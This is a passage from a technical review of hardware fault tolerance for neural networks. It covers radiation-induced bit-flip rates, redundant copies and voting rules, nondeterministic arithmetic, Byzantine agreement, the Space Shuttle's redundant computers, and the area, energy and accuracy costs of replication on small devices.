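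Other designs are more likely to stop. Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues (2026), in *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger*, injected 1.44 million flips into a simulated circuit from the Belle II particle physics experiment. The circuit uses a neural network to help decide in real time which collisions to record, but 45 per cent of its signals lie outside the network. They looked for stalls, timeouts and malformed output, and did not count wrong answers. When faults were spread throughout the design, the circuit failed in one of these ways after about 24 faults on average. The existing checks detected a failure only after about 60 faults, because an internal stage can stall well before the final output is affected.

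The proton-beam test by Memon and colleagues also produced more interruptions (seven) than episodes of silent errors (two). Four of the interruptions required a reboot or board reset, and one required switching the power off and on. The team may have missed some silent errors, since it had usable output records for only 62 of 92 test blocks. On a reconfigurable chip like theirs, bit flips can also alter the circuit. AMD's *SEU and Soft Error Rate Measurements* estimates that one in 20 flips in the bits that define the circuit causes a malfunction in a typical design, and at most one in 10.

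### How often bits flip in orbit and on the ground

Tedeschi and colleagues cite an estimate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ upsets (bit flips) per bit per day in low Earth orbit. A network with 10 million 8-bit weights has 80 million bits, so it would have 0.04 flips per day, or one about every 25 days. Only one flip in eight would hit the top bit of a weight, or one about every 200 days. For geostationary orbit, they cite a measurement-based prediction of 4.66 × 10⁻⁹ upsets per bit per day for a 28-nanometre memory chip, which would give the same network one flip about every 2.7 days. These rates depend on the type of memory and the shielding.

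On the ground, flips are much rarer. AMD publishes rates measured on its own chips and adjusted to conditions in New York City, in FIT, or failures per billion hours. In its 16- and 7-nanometre chips, the on-chip memory blocks that can hold weights have a rate of 15 FIT per million bits. For the same 10 million weights, that is 1,200 FIT, or one flip in about 95 years. AMD's estimation tool also counts flips caused by alpha particles from the chip's own materials, which shortens the interval to between 65 and 84 years.

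Older chips are more vulnerable. AMD's 28-nanometre memory blocks have rates of 42 to 72 FIT per million bits, which gives one flip every 20 to 34 years. Its 65-nanometre memory would have one about every two years. *Trikarenos* (Rogenmoser, Wiese and colleagues, 2024) reports a cross-section of up to 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁴ square centimetres per bit for a different 28-nanometre chip, tested in neutron and proton beams. At the natural rate of 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, that upper value implies a flip about every ten years.

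A fault rate that hardly matters to one owner can matter to a manufacturer, because 1,000 deployed units together have 1,000 times the failure rate of one (AMD, *Reliability Estimation*). If a million cars each ran the example network continuously on recent chips, about 29 weights would flip per day across the fleet, and most of those flips would be harmless.

Hardware faults can also cause errors without changing the stored weights. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports a proton-beam test of Google's Trillium, a large accelerator for data centres. Silent data corruption occurred about once per 17 rad of radiation, mostly because of faults in logic and on-chip memory. A well-shielded satellite in low Earth orbit would receive about 150 rad a year, so one chip would produce a silent error about every 41 days. At one inference per second,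 this is roughly one error in 3 million inferences, which the paper describes as probably acceptable for inference. That rate might be too high for a collision-avoidance system.

### Are experimental error rates realistic?

Many experiments corrupt between one bit in 10 million and one bit in 10,000. The table shows how long the example network would take to reach these bit error rates if its weights were never reloaded or repaired. The ground-level column uses 15 FIT per million bits. The last column uses the highest rate that Tedeschi and colleagues cite for extreme solar events in geostationary orbit, one upset per 100 bits per day.

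| Bit error rate | Flipped bits | Low Earth orbit | Geostationary orbit | Ground level | Extreme solar event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 8 | 200 days | 21 days | 760 years | 0.9 seconds |
| 10⁻⁶ | 80 | 5.5 years | 215 days | 7,600 years | 9 seconds |
| 10⁻⁵ | 800 | 55 years | 5.9 years | 76,000 years | 86 seconds |
| 10⁻⁴ | 8,000 | 550 years | 59 years | 760,000 years | 14 minutes |

Accumulated faults can therefore explain fault rates of up to about 10⁻⁶ on a five-year mission in low Earth orbit, and higher rates in geostationary orbit. They cannot explain rates this high on a device that reloads its weights every day, or on any ground-level device with this kind of memory. Radiation produces a rate of 10⁻⁴ within a mission's lifetime only during an extreme solar event.

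The gap is much wider for intermediate values, which exist only briefly. Mubarik and colleagues found that quality fell by less than 1 per cent when at most one value in 10,000 had a random flip, and collapsed near one in 1,000. They call these fault rates realistic. For 16-bit numbers, one flip per 10,000 values is a bit error rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁶. The probability that radiation would flip a given bit during a 23-millisecond inference in low Earth orbit is about 10⁻¹⁶, tens of billions of times lower. Even during the extreme solar event, it would be about 2,000 times lower than that error rate.

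Low-voltage operation is a more plausible source of such error rates, and Mubarik and colleagues list it among their reasons for studying them. Lowering a memory's supply voltage saves energy but makes some cells unreliable, so the designer in effect chooses the error rate. Mubarik and colleagues cite several earlier methods that tolerate the resulting faults and save 20 to 37 per cent of the energy while losing less than 1 per cent of accuracy, though most require retraining the network.

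Deliberate attacks can cause higher bit error rates than any in the table. The pulses in the VGG-11 experiments corrupted about 15 per cent of the bytes in their target area, so at least 2 per cent of the bits there were wrong. An attacker can also aim at the most sensitive layers, whereas radiation strikes at random. If all the copies of a network share a chip, one pulse might also make them fail together, which is called a common-cause failure.

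## How is a neural network replicated, and why is it hard to keep the copies in step?

The designer of a redundant network chooses which part to copy, where to compare the copies and what counts as agreement. The copies need identical inputs, must finish in time for the vote, and must have their correct weights and data restored after a fault. These tasks are simple for three small circuits on one clock, but harder for three computers that each run a network under an operating system.

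### From whole computers to single multiplications

Ulbrich, Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Eliminating Single Points of Failure in Software-Based Redundancy*, use the term "sphere of replication" for the part of a system that is replicated. The sphere can be as large as a computer or as small as one multiplication. Comparing the copies' results at the sphere's boundary can reveal a fault inside it that changes a result, but not a fault outside it, such as a corrupted image that all the copies receive or a bit flip in the result after the vote.

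| Copied part | What the voter compares | When it can catch a fault | Hardware faults that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole computer | Output commands, or signals on the data bus | After each control cycle, or at the next clock tick | Faults in shared sensors |
| Processor core | Signals leaving the core | Within a few clock cycles | Faults in memory the cores share |
| Whole network | Scores or labels | After a full inference | Faults in shared image processing |
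| Layer | Activations | At the end of the layer | Faults in layers with only one copy |
| Neuron | Nothing: later neurons combine the copies' signals | Never, although the copies can mask it | Faults in too many copies of one neuron |
| Arithmetic unit | Products or sums | After each operation | Corrupted weights and control signals |
| None: the same hardware repeats the work | Results of successive runs | After the second run | Permanent faults and corrupted weights |

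Model errors escape at every level.

For each image the small traffic-sign network described earlier processes, a voter could compare one label, 43 scores, or the results of 1.9 million multiply-add operations. Comparing more often reveals a fault sooner and leaves the device less work to repeat, but it takes more circuitry or time.

In *Hybrid Convolutional Neural Networks with Reliability Guarantee*, Doran and Veljanovska (2024) replicate the smallest unit, a single multiplication. Their program performs each multiplication twice, compares the products and repeats the operation if they differ. An error counter rises by a set amount after each mismatch and falls by one after each correct operation, so the program tolerates an isolated error but reports a failure after two in a row. This method roughly doubled the running time of one layer in an unoptimised test. Like other forms of time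 redundancy, it cannot detect a flipped bit in a stored weight.

Copying neurons removes the need for a voter. *Abstraction in Neural Networks* (2024) analyses this method for neurons that either fire or stay silent. In its design, every copy of a neuron sends its signal to every copy of the next neuron. The copies have lower firing thresholds than the original, so they still fire when some of their inputs fail. But nothing reports a fault, so failed copies can accumulate unnoticed. The copies may also fire on an input slightly too weak for the original neuron.

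A device can also replace broken arithmetic units instead of outvoting them. A grid of units can have one spare for each row or column, but a row's single spare cannot cover two faults in that row. *Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* (2022) describes a shared group of spare units that can take over from faulty ones anywhere in the grid, up to the size of the group. Replacement suits permanent faults, because the device must first locate the broken unit.

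### Rules for deciding that copies agree

A voter for identical copies can use one of several rules:

- Bit-exact match accepts a result if at least two copies agree in every bit.
- Match within a tolerance accepts small differences between scores.
- Combining the scores takes the median or the average of the three values for each label, then picks the label with the highest result.
- Majority of labels ignores the scores and counts only each copy's final choice.

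These rules can give different results. In the invented example below, copies A and B are healthy but differ slightly because of rounding, and copy C has a hardware fault.

| Copy | Stop | Limit 80 | Road works | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50.1 | 50.0 | 10.0 | stop |
| B | 50.0 | 50.1 | 10.0 | limit 80 |
| C (faulty) | 0.0 | 60.0 | 200.0 | road works |

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Bit-exact match | No decision |
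| Match within 0.2, using the first copy that matches another | Stop |
| Median of each score (50.0, 50.1, 10.0) | Limit 80 |
| Average of each score (33.4, 53.4, 73.3) | Road works |
| Majority of labels | No decision |

Much of this disagreement comes from the near tie between "stop" and "limit 80". If both healthy copies gave "stop" about 70 and "limit 80" about 30, the tolerance, median and label rules would all choose "stop", but the average would still choose "road works". One faulty copy can move an average by any amount, and a single flipped exponent bit can produce a number near 10³⁸. The median of three scores always lies within the range of the two healthy copies' scores.

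With a tolerance of 0.2, a score of 50.15 matches both 50.0 and 50.3, but those two do not match each other, so the voter needs another rule. The voter also rejects healthy copies if the tolerance is too narrow and keeps a damaged copy in service if it is too wide. Ulbrich and colleagues point out that it is hard to find a suitable tolerance for the outputs of a complex control program. In their small helicopter, they applied the tolerance to the readings of three gyroscopes instead, because the sensors' data sheets state how much healthy readings can differ. All three copies of the control program then used the same chosen reading, so the voter could require their outputs to match exactly.

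### Why healthy copies can differ in the last digits

Even with identical inputs, floating-point results can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, then adds 0.004 and rounds to 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Each neuron may add hundreds of products, and a parallel processor splits this sum into parts. Healthy copies can therefore differ if their hardware or software splits the sum differently.

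In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most such differences in language models to changes in the number of users' requests a server processes together. The size of this batch affects how the software splits each sum. Many programmers had instead blamed the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work. The lab sent the same prompt to a large model 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, and received 80 different answers. All of them had the same first 102 tokens, or pieces of text. After that, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and the other eight with "New York City". When the lab kept the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

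Fixed ordering is slower because the software can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 responses took 42 seconds instead of 26. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a throughput drop of up to 52 per cent in another serving system. Newer methods try to reduce the slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the ordinary software but pads batches to a fixed shape. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text at full speed, then checks it and redoes any part that fails the check. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this makes the overhead roughly proportional to the share of requests that need repeatable answers.

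A small device that processes one image at a time has a constant batch size, so it avoids this source of variation. Identical hardware helps too. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) ran a language model ten times on each of seven types of graphics processor and found no variation between runs on the same type. But *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports an operation that gave three different results over 10,000 runs on AMD hardware.

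*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) tested a small image classifier on four Raspberry Pi computers with three processor designs. When all four used the same type of arithmetic routine, their outputs were identical for all 1,000 test images. Switching one computer to a different routine changed every floating-point output. On average, only the first 15 of the 23 fraction bits still matched, but no label changed. Voting on labels would therefore have worked in this test, but a vote that required bit-exact outputs would have failed on every image.

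With 8-bit integers, the outputs were identical even with different routines. They were also identical for two larger classifiers, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2, on two processors that use different instructions for integer arithmetic. Integer addition does not round, so the order of the additions does not matter as long as the sum fits in its register. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra show that a 32-bit register can hold the sum of up to 131,072 products of 8-bit numbers, far more than these networks need.

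Integer arithmetic does not guarantee matching results on all hardware. Some Intel-type processors add pairs of products in a 16-bit register that cannot hold more than 32,767. The sum 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 is 36,900, so the processor stores 32,767 instead. The routine determines which products share a register, so the result can again depend on the order of the additions. *MLVC* (2026), a study of video compression, also found differences when it ran one simple 8-bit layer on various devices and software packages. One likely cause was different rounding during conversion to and from integers.

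Bit-exact voting is therefore practical for copies with the same processor, software and number format, and it need not slow them down. The designer should still test the exact combination. Mixing formats would cause frequent false alarms. For example, the 8-bit and floating-point versions of MobileNetV2 gave different labels to 40 of 500 images.

### Two out of two and two out of three

Safety engineers describe a voting arrangement by how many copies must agree. Two-out-of-two is a form of DMR in which a disagreement puts the system into a safe state, for example by stopping a robot arm. Two-out-of-three is ordinary TMR.

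Suppose each copy independently gives a wrong answer once in 100 inferences, a far higher rate than hardware faults normally cause. The two-out-of-two system then gives no answer about twice in 100 inferences. It gives a wrong answer only when both copies make the same mistake, which happens at most once in 10,000 inferences. By the formula for three copies, the two-out-of-three system lacks a correct majority about three times in 10,000. Two copies therefore suit machines that can stop safely, and three suit those that need an answer to keep operating, such as an aircraft in flight.

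Hans Dermot Doran's group at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences has studied these arrangements for neural networks. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) presented one image 10,000 times to a digit-reading network on a reconfigurable chip and got the same scores each time. They expected two identical networks to disagree only after a random hardware fault, so they did not test a pair. The experiment supports checking that copies' scores match exactly on that chip, but it did not measure how many faults a second copy would catch.

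Doran and Reif tested pairs of different networks, or versions. Two versions misread 0.42 and 0.49 per cent of the test images on their own. When both had to choose the same digit, the pair gave a wrong answer for 0.21 per cent of the images and no answer for 0.46 per cent. When the researchers added the two sets of scores instead, the pair always gave an answer and was wrong 0.37 per cent of the time. Requiring agreement prevented more wrong answers but also withheld some right ones.

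### When the voter is a program

On a small device, the voter is often a few lines of code on an ordinary processor, and a bit flip can corrupt its data or make it take the wrong branch.

Ulbrich and colleagues measured the risk in their helicopter's flight-control software by flipping single bits in the processor's registers while an ordinary software voter was running. Of the 10,933 flips that had any effect, 1,223 (11 per cent) caused silent data corruption, in which the voter passed on a wrong result although all three copies had produced correct ones.

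Their remedy was to encode the values before the vote. Each copy multiplies its result by a large constant, then adds its own signature number and a time stamp. Suppose the constant is 1,009, the signatures of two copies are 100 and 40, and the time stamp is 3. If both copies produce the result 5, the encoded values are 5,148 and 5,088. These differ by 60, as the signatures do, so the voter can check that the results are equal without decoding them. If a bit flip changes 5,148 to 5,149, subtracting the signature and time stamp leaves 5,046, which is not a multiple of 1,009, so the receiver detects the error. An outdated result has the wrong time stamp and fails the same check.

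The voter also adds a number to the winning value, and this number depends on the voter's comparisons. If the voter takes a wrong branch, the number does not match the decision it reports, and decoding fails. In the tests, 25,910 bit flips affected the encoded voter and none caused silent data corruption. The encoded voter took 78 microseconds instead of 10, but the whole scheme added only about 7 per cent to the running time of the triplicated flight control. The tests covered only single-bit flips, so they do not show how the voter would handle wider corruption.

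### Keeping the copies in step

The copies must first receive identical inputs. If three copies each fetch the latest image from a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, a copy that asks a few milliseconds late may get the next picture. The copies can then disagree even though all three are working correctly. One solution is to have a single component capture each image, number it and send it to every copy. The copies attach the number to their results so that the voter compares answers about the same image. Any random numbers or clock readings the program uses must also be the same in every copy.

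The copies have to finish at nearly the same time, or the voter has to wait. In *Dependable Neural Networks Through Redundancy, A Comparison of Redundant Architectures*, Doran, Ielpo and colleagues (2021) ran the same object detector on two Jetson TX1 boards, an older relative of the Orin Nano. Each board processed 500 images 100 times. The boards' running times followed different patterns, with unusually slow runs at different points. The researchers suspected the operating system caused the slow runs but could not explain the difference between the boards. They concluded that such a pair would need a way to synchronise its inputs and clocks.

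A crashed copy never returns a result, so the voter needs a time-out, after which it treats a missing result as a fault. The time-out must be long enough not to exclude healthy copies that are merely slow, but short enough for the whole system to meet its deadline. Separate STM32N6 boards running MobileNet v2, for example, would have only about 10 milliseconds per image left to distribute the image, wait for the slowest copy, vote and act. A two-out-of-three voter can save time by releasing a result as soon as two copies agree and checking the third afterwards.

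After a disagreement, the system has to repair the outvoted copy. For an image classifier, this mainly means reloading the weights from a protected store or a healthy copy and checking them. A network that stores information from earlier inputs, such as one that tracks moving objects, also needs the current contents of that memory. Without them, the repaired copy's outputs would still differ from those of the other copies, even though its hardware works.

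*Recovery from Soft Errors in Triplicated Computer Systems Operating in Lock-Step* (Koenig and Holt, 1979) describes an early system with automatic recovery. Three microcomputers ran the same program from a single clock, and a circuit compared them at every tick. If one differed from the other two, the circuit immediately disconnected its output. All three computers then restarted at the same point in the program, and a working one copied its memory to the faulty one. Koenig and Holt added idle time to the program so that the restart took equally long whether or not an error had occurred. Their circuit compared only one of the eight data lines, which was enough to demonstrate the method but not to protect a real system.

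*Hybrid Modular Redundancy* (2023) describes a faster method for a group of processor cores intended for space. In each clock cycle without an error, extra hardware saves the contents of the core's registers and its position in the program to a backup protected by an error-correcting code. If one of three cores fails, the voters reject its output, and the hardware reloads the cores from the backup.

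### Lockstep, with or without a delay

Running copies cycle by cycle from a common clock is called lockstep. Doran and Veljanovska describe typical lockstep processors as executing the same instructions within two clock cycles of each other. A circuit compares the signals they send to memory and other devices, so it can detect when one processor requests an instruction from the wrong address, long before the program produces a wrong result.

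The delay of up to two cycles is often deliberate. A brief drop in the supply voltage can disturb both processors at once, and if they are executing the same instruction, they may make the same error, which the comparison will not detect. When one processor runs two cycles behind the other, the drop hits them at different points in the program and is more likely to cause different errors. The comparison circuit holds back the leading processor's signals by two cycles so that it still compares matching instructions. The delay does not help against a lasting shared fault, such as a corrupted weight in memory that both processors read.

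Lockstep is difficult to apply to ready-made graphics modules, because their schedulers control when each part of a calculation runs. Doran and colleagues considered reconfigurable chips more suitable, because a designer can place two network accelerators on the same chip, drive them from one clock and send them the same data at the same time. The group was still building this circuit when it published, so its measurements show the timing problem but not whether the circuit solves it.

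### The Space Shuttle's computers

NASA's Space Shuttle had most of these problems with conventional software. *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* (Sklaroff, 1976) describes the design. The Shuttle carried five identical computers. During launch, re-entry and landing, four of them ran the same flight-control program, while the fifth did less critical work.

Each sensor in a redundant group had its own data line, or bus. One computer requested a reading and the others listened on the same bus, so all four computers received the same data. They exchanged signals at set points in the program to stay synchronised. Without this exchange, they might have used slightly different data, and their commands would have diverged.

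In each cycle, every computer added up its critical commands and sent the total to the others. The computers compared these totals bit by bit, which took less than 0.2 per cent of their processing capacity. If two computers' totals differed twice in a row, each voted that the other had failed. A separate test caught computers that did not respond in time. If a computer received at least two votes against it, dedicated circuitry reported the failure to the crew.

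The final vote on the commands took place in the actuators. Each control surface's actuator had four channels, one for each computer, and combined their forces. Three healthy channels could overpower a faulty one, so the computers did not have to detect a failure instantly.

After two failures, the two remaining computers could no longer settle a disagreement by voting, so each had to test itself. Sklaroff calculated that if these tests identified a faulty computer only half the time, the pair would be no more reliable than one computer. The chosen tests covered about 89 per cent of the critical hardware in the central processor.

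The risk of losing the whole set also depended on when computers were restored after transient faults. If transient faults were twice as common as permanent ones, never restoring a computer would make that loss 16 times as likely as restoring it every time, while restoring it only during quiet periods in orbit would make the loss 1.6 times as likely. Sklaroff considered restoring computers only in quiet periods good enough, because doing so during launch or landing would have complicated the most critical moments.

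### When copies receive conflicting messages

A shared bus makes it likely that every computer receives the same data. Separate connections make this less likely. Suppose board A reads a sensor and sends the value to boards B and C. A damaged transmitter may produce a voltage between the levels for 0 and 1, which B reads as 1 and C as 0. B and C then both work correctly, but on different inputs. A fault that looks different to different observers is called a Byzantine fault. Byzantine agreement procedures give all healthy participants the same value despite such faults.

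With three boards, exchanging reports does not solve the problem. B has received a 1 from A, but C reports receiving a 0. Either A sent conflicting values or C's report is false, and B cannot determine which. B must use the 1, because C might be the faulty board and A healthy. C has received a 0 from A and a report of a 1 from B, so by the same reasoning it must use the 0. If A is the faulty board, the two healthy boards end up with different values.

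A fourth board, D, removes the ambiguity. B, C and D each receive a value from A, send it to the other two and take the majority of the three values. If A is faulty, the other boards all hold the same three values, so they reach the same result. If C is faulty, B and D each hold two correct values and one wrong one, so the majority is correct.

The same argument applies to any larger number of faults, f. If 3f participants are split into three groups of f and all the faults fall in one group, that group can mislead the other two just as a single faulty board misleads two healthy ones. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that agreement requires at least 3f + 1 participants and that this number is enough, so tolerating one fault takes four participants and tolerating two takes seven.

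An ordinary majority vote needs only 2f + 1 copies to tolerate f faults if the copies start with the same input and a working voter sees all their results. Byzantine agreement is needed when the copies must agree among themselves and their connections can deliver different values to different copies. Digital signatures reduce the number of copies that Byzantine agreement requires. If a faulty board cannot forge A's signature, C can prove to B that A sent conflicting values, so three boards can tolerate one fault.

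Three copies of a network on one chip do not need Byzantine agreement if they read the same image from the same memory, but they all depend on that memory.

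## What does full replication cost on a small device?

Replicating a network takes more chip area, memory, energy or time, and a small device has little of any of them to spare. Which one increases most depends on whether the copies run at the same time on separate hardware or one after another on the same hardware.

### Copies side by side and copies in turn

Suppose one copy occupies chip area a, stores W bytes of weights, needs B bytes of working memory, and takes time t and uses energy E for each inference. It draws power p while it runs, so E = p × t. The voter occupies area v and uses energy e. Coordination takes time c, which covers distributing the input, waiting for the slowest copy and voting.

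| Cost | N copies side by side | N copies in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip area | N × a + v | a + v |
| Weight storage | N × W | W, or N × W if each run has its own weights |
| Weights read per answer | N × W, or W if the copies share each read | N × W |
| Working memory | N × B | B, plus the saved outputs |
| Energy per answer | N × E + e | N × E + e |
| Power while running | N × p | p |
| Time per answer | t + c | N × t + c |

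Running the copies one after another saves chip area but not energy. It also saves storage if every run uses the same stored weights, but comparing their outputs then can't reveal bit flips in those weights.

On the STM32N6 microcontroller, for example, one MobileNet v2 inference draws 257 milliwatts for 23.2 milliseconds, which uses about 6 millijoules. At 30 images per second, one copy draws an average of 0.18 watts, and three copies on three chips draw 0.54 watts. A 10-watt-hour battery that powered nothing else would last 56 hours with one copy and 19 hours with three. If each inference reads every weight once, one copy reads 124 MB of weights per second from flash memory. Three copies reading separately from a single flash chip would need 372 MB per second, and would delay one another if the chip could not deliver that much.

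Nearly all of this power turns into heat. In their lowest power mode, three Jetson Orin Nano modules can give off 21 watts, compared with 7 for one module, which matters in a sealed camera housing without a fan. A processor that gets too hot usually lowers its clock speed, so heat can also slow inference.

Voting time depends on what the voter compares. Comparing a few dozen scores takes microseconds, but comparing every stored weight before each inference can take a large share of the running time, as the measurements below from another Jetson board show.

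### Two copies fit the deadline, three do not

Suppose a network takes 40 milliseconds per inference, coordination takes 5 milliseconds, and the device must respond within 100 milliseconds of receiving an image. One processor can run two copies in turn, which takes 2 × 40 + 5 = 85 milliseconds. Three copies would take 125 milliseconds and miss the deadline.

If the two runs disagree, a third would finish too late to break the tie, so the device needs another response, such as braking or keeping its previous decision. If late answers are sometimes acceptable, the processor can do the third run only when the first two disagree. The average amount of computation is then close to that of two runs.

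A second processor solves the problem, because one processor can run two copies while the other runs the third, and the vote is ready after 85 milliseconds. With three processors, it is ready after 45 milliseconds. The designer could instead keep the single processor and choose a faster network. Three runs fit if each takes at most (100 − 5)/3, or about 32 milliseconds, which is a fifth less than before.

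A device can meet the deadline for one image and still fall behind the camera. If replication raises the processing time to 85 milliseconds per image, the processor can handle fewer than 12 images per second, compared with 25 when it runs a single copy.

### Why "three times the cost" is only a first estimate

Triplication costs less than three times as much as a single copy if the copies share some parts. The three copies may use one camera, one power supply and one circuit that prepares the images. Within an accelerator, they can also share control logic and memory reads. However, the vote does not protect the shared parts.

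*RedMulE-FT* (Wiese, Item and colleagues, 2025) describes an accelerator with 12 rows of arithmetic units that sends each weight to all the rows at once. In its fault-tolerant mode, neighbouring rows compute the same results, and a circuit compares them before they are stored. The second copy needs no extra arithmetic units or memory reads. But a weight corrupted on its way to the rows would reach both copies, and they would agree on a wrong result. The design therefore gives each weight a parity bit, which records whether the weight has an odd or even number of 1s, and every arithmetic unit checks this bit when the weight arrives.

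*FORTALESA* (Cherezova, Jutman and Jenihhin, 2025) addresses the same danger by giving each copy separate paths. Each unit in the grid normally passes weights, including corrupted ones, to the unit below it. When the grid runs in duplicate, each unit instead passes its values to the next unit in the same copy. This keeps a corrupted weight within one copy but requires additional wiring.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) write in *Soft Error Tolerant Convolutional Neural Networks on FPGAs With Ensemble Learning* that TMR more than triples logic and power, because it needs voters as well as the three copies. The hardware required also grows with the number of tasks. In a 2023 presentation on network accelerators, IHP, a German microelectronics institute, pointed out that a device with a separate accelerator for each of three tasks would need nine accelerators for TMR.

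On reconfigurable chips, the overhead depends on how the chip stores the definition of its circuit. Most use ordinary memory cells, so a particle can alter the circuit, and the standard remedy is to triplicate the logic. According to *Enabling Low-Latency Machine learning on Radiation-Hard FPGAs with hls4ml* (2026), this takes at least three times the logic, uses more power and makes the design harder. Some chips, such as Microchip's PolarFire family, store the definition in flash cells, which are immune to these upsets, so designers using them can concentrate on protecting the data.

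### Measured overheads

Published measurements differ in what the designers copied and in what they used as a baseline.

*Hybrid Modular Redundancy* simulated a cluster of 12 small processor cores multiplying 24-by-24 matrices at 430 MHz. In the baseline, all 12 cores worked independently. The redundant modes grouped the same cores into six pairs or four triples and used circuits to compare their signals. A further test used software on the cores for copying and checking instead of these circuits.

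Tedeschi and colleagues list figures for a reconfigurable chip with three complete network accelerators, which either work on different tasks or all do the same task and vote. The listed time per answer is 5.21 microseconds for different tasks and 15.7 microseconds with voting. The first figure is almost exactly a third of the second, which suggests that it is an average over three accelerators working in parallel, and that voting does not make an individual answer take three times as long.

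*Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* compares a digit-reading circuit on a PolarFire chip with a version that triplicates the memories for neurons and weights. *Triple Modular Redundancy Used in Field Programmable Neural Networks* (Krcma, Kotasek and Lojda, 2017) triplicates the circuit for a single neuron on an older reconfigurable chip. *Timing Fragility Aware Selective Hardening of RISCV Soft Processors* (2026) triplicates an entire small processor built from the cells of a reconfigurable chip.

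| System | What runs in duplicate or triplicate | Result compared with the unprotected version |
|---|---|---|
| *Hybrid Modular Redundancy* | Cores in pairs | 53% of the speed, 0.3% more chip area |
| *Hybrid Modular Redundancy* | Cores in threes | 36% of the speed, 0.7% more chip area |
| *Hybrid Modular Redundancy* | Software copies in threes | 30% of the speed, no added circuits |
| Wiese and colleagues | Rows of arithmetic units in pairs, plus most control logic | 50% of the speed, 25% more accelerator area |
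| Three accelerators, listed by Tedeschi and colleagues | Whole accelerators in threes | 3 times the time and energy per answer, 2.4% more power |
| *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* | Memories in threes | 108 KB of memory instead of 36 KB, 5% more logic |
| Krcma and colleagues | One neuron's circuit in threes | 3.3 times the logic, 2.5 times the registers |
| *Timing Fragility Aware Selective Hardening of RISCV Soft Processors* | Whole processor in threes | About 2.8 times the area |

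The first five rows describe hardware that can also run without redundancy. Grouping it for redundancy adds little area but cuts speed by a half or two-thirds. The accelerator of Tedeschi and colleagues also runs at about half speed in redundant mode. In the last three rows, the designers added hardware, which increased area or memory use.

The core cluster slowed by slightly less than the number of copies would suggest. Software copying was slower than hardware copying because the copies competed for memory and took time to check one another's results. The accelerator with paired rows needed only 2.3 per cent more area to protect its data. Most of the remaining increase in area came from duplicating control circuits, which take up a large share of such a small accelerator and would take up less of a larger one.

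Krcma and colleagues also triplicated each block inside the neuron separately, with its own voters. This used 2.7 times the logic instead of 3.3, because the wiring between the blocks was not triplicated. It used more registers, though, because the voters needed some. The researchers had to turn off a setting in the design software that would have removed the duplicate registers.

None of these results covers all the resources a device uses. The neuron and core-cluster studies report no energy figures, for example, and the neuron figures come from design software rather than a working chip. The results are most useful for estimating one resource at a time.

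### Why networks leave little room for copies

Many conventional control programs use only a fraction of their processor's time, so a second and third copy can run in the idle time. But with a neural network, designers can often use spare memory and time to improve accuracy, by choosing a larger network or sharper images. The finished product therefore tends to use most of the hardware's capacity. MobileNet v2, for example, uses most of the STM32N6's time between images.

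The arithmetic units are also busy for most of an inference, since a network consists largely of multiplications and additions that can run in parallel. Dave and colleagues attribute the large overheads of DMR and TMR to this heavy computation. Jagannathan, Mody and colleagues (2024) call tripling the processing blocks in embedded AI chips a "significant silicon area adder" in *Efficient Fault Tolerant Architecture for Neural Network Compute*.

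But not every layer keeps every unit busy, and idle units can run copies almost for free. Cherezova and colleagues give formulas that show the effect. Their grid has n rows and n columns of arithmetic units. Each row handles one position in the output image, and each column handles one output channel, which is the result of one filter. If a layer has P positions and K channels, and each output is the sum of M products, one copy takes

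⌈P/n⌉ × ⌈K/n⌉ × (M + 2n − 2) clock cycles,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. The first two factors count how many times the grid has to be filled. The last is the time for one filling, including the time the data need to cross the grid. With two copies, half the columns are available for different results, and the time becomes

⌈P/n⌉ × ⌈2K/n⌉ × (M + 3n/2 − 1).

With three copies in groups of three units, it is

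⌈3P/(2n)⌉ × ⌈2K/n⌉ × (M + 7n/6 − 1).

The table applies these formulas to a 12-by-12 grid, 144 positions and 100 products per output.

| Copies | Layer with 24 channels | Layer with 6 channels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,928 cycles | 1,464 cycles |
| 2 | 5,616 cycles (1.9 times) | 1,404 cycles (0.96 times) |
| 3 | 8,136 cycles (2.8 times) | 2,034 cycles (1.4 times) |

The layer with 24 channels fills the grid, so each extra copy adds almost the full running time of the original. The layer with 6 channels leaves half the columns idle. A second copy fits into them, and the calculated time even falls slightly because the formula includes a shorter path across the grid. A designer who measures how much of the hardware each layer uses may therefore find that running two copies takes much less than twice the time.

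### Accuracy on a fixed budget

If the hardware has no idle time, replication can make a network less accurate even when nothing breaks. Three copies that run in turn each get less than a third of the available time. The designer then has to choose a smaller network, and smaller networks usually make more model errors, which the vote cannot correct.

Rajagede, Santriaji and colleagues (2025), in *NAPER*, measured this loss on a Jetson Nano, an older and slower relative of the Orin Nano with 4 GB of memory. They used image classifiers from the ResNet family, which come in versions with different numbers of layers. Each protection scheme could use the best version that met the deadline. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, the results with a deadline of 200 milliseconds were:

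| Scheme | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| One unprotected network | 75% |
| Triplicated network (TMR) | 67% |
| NAPER, with two different networks | 74% |

Time was the scarce resource here. The networks in the study's memory tests have fewer than a million weights each, so three copies would easily fit in 4 GB.

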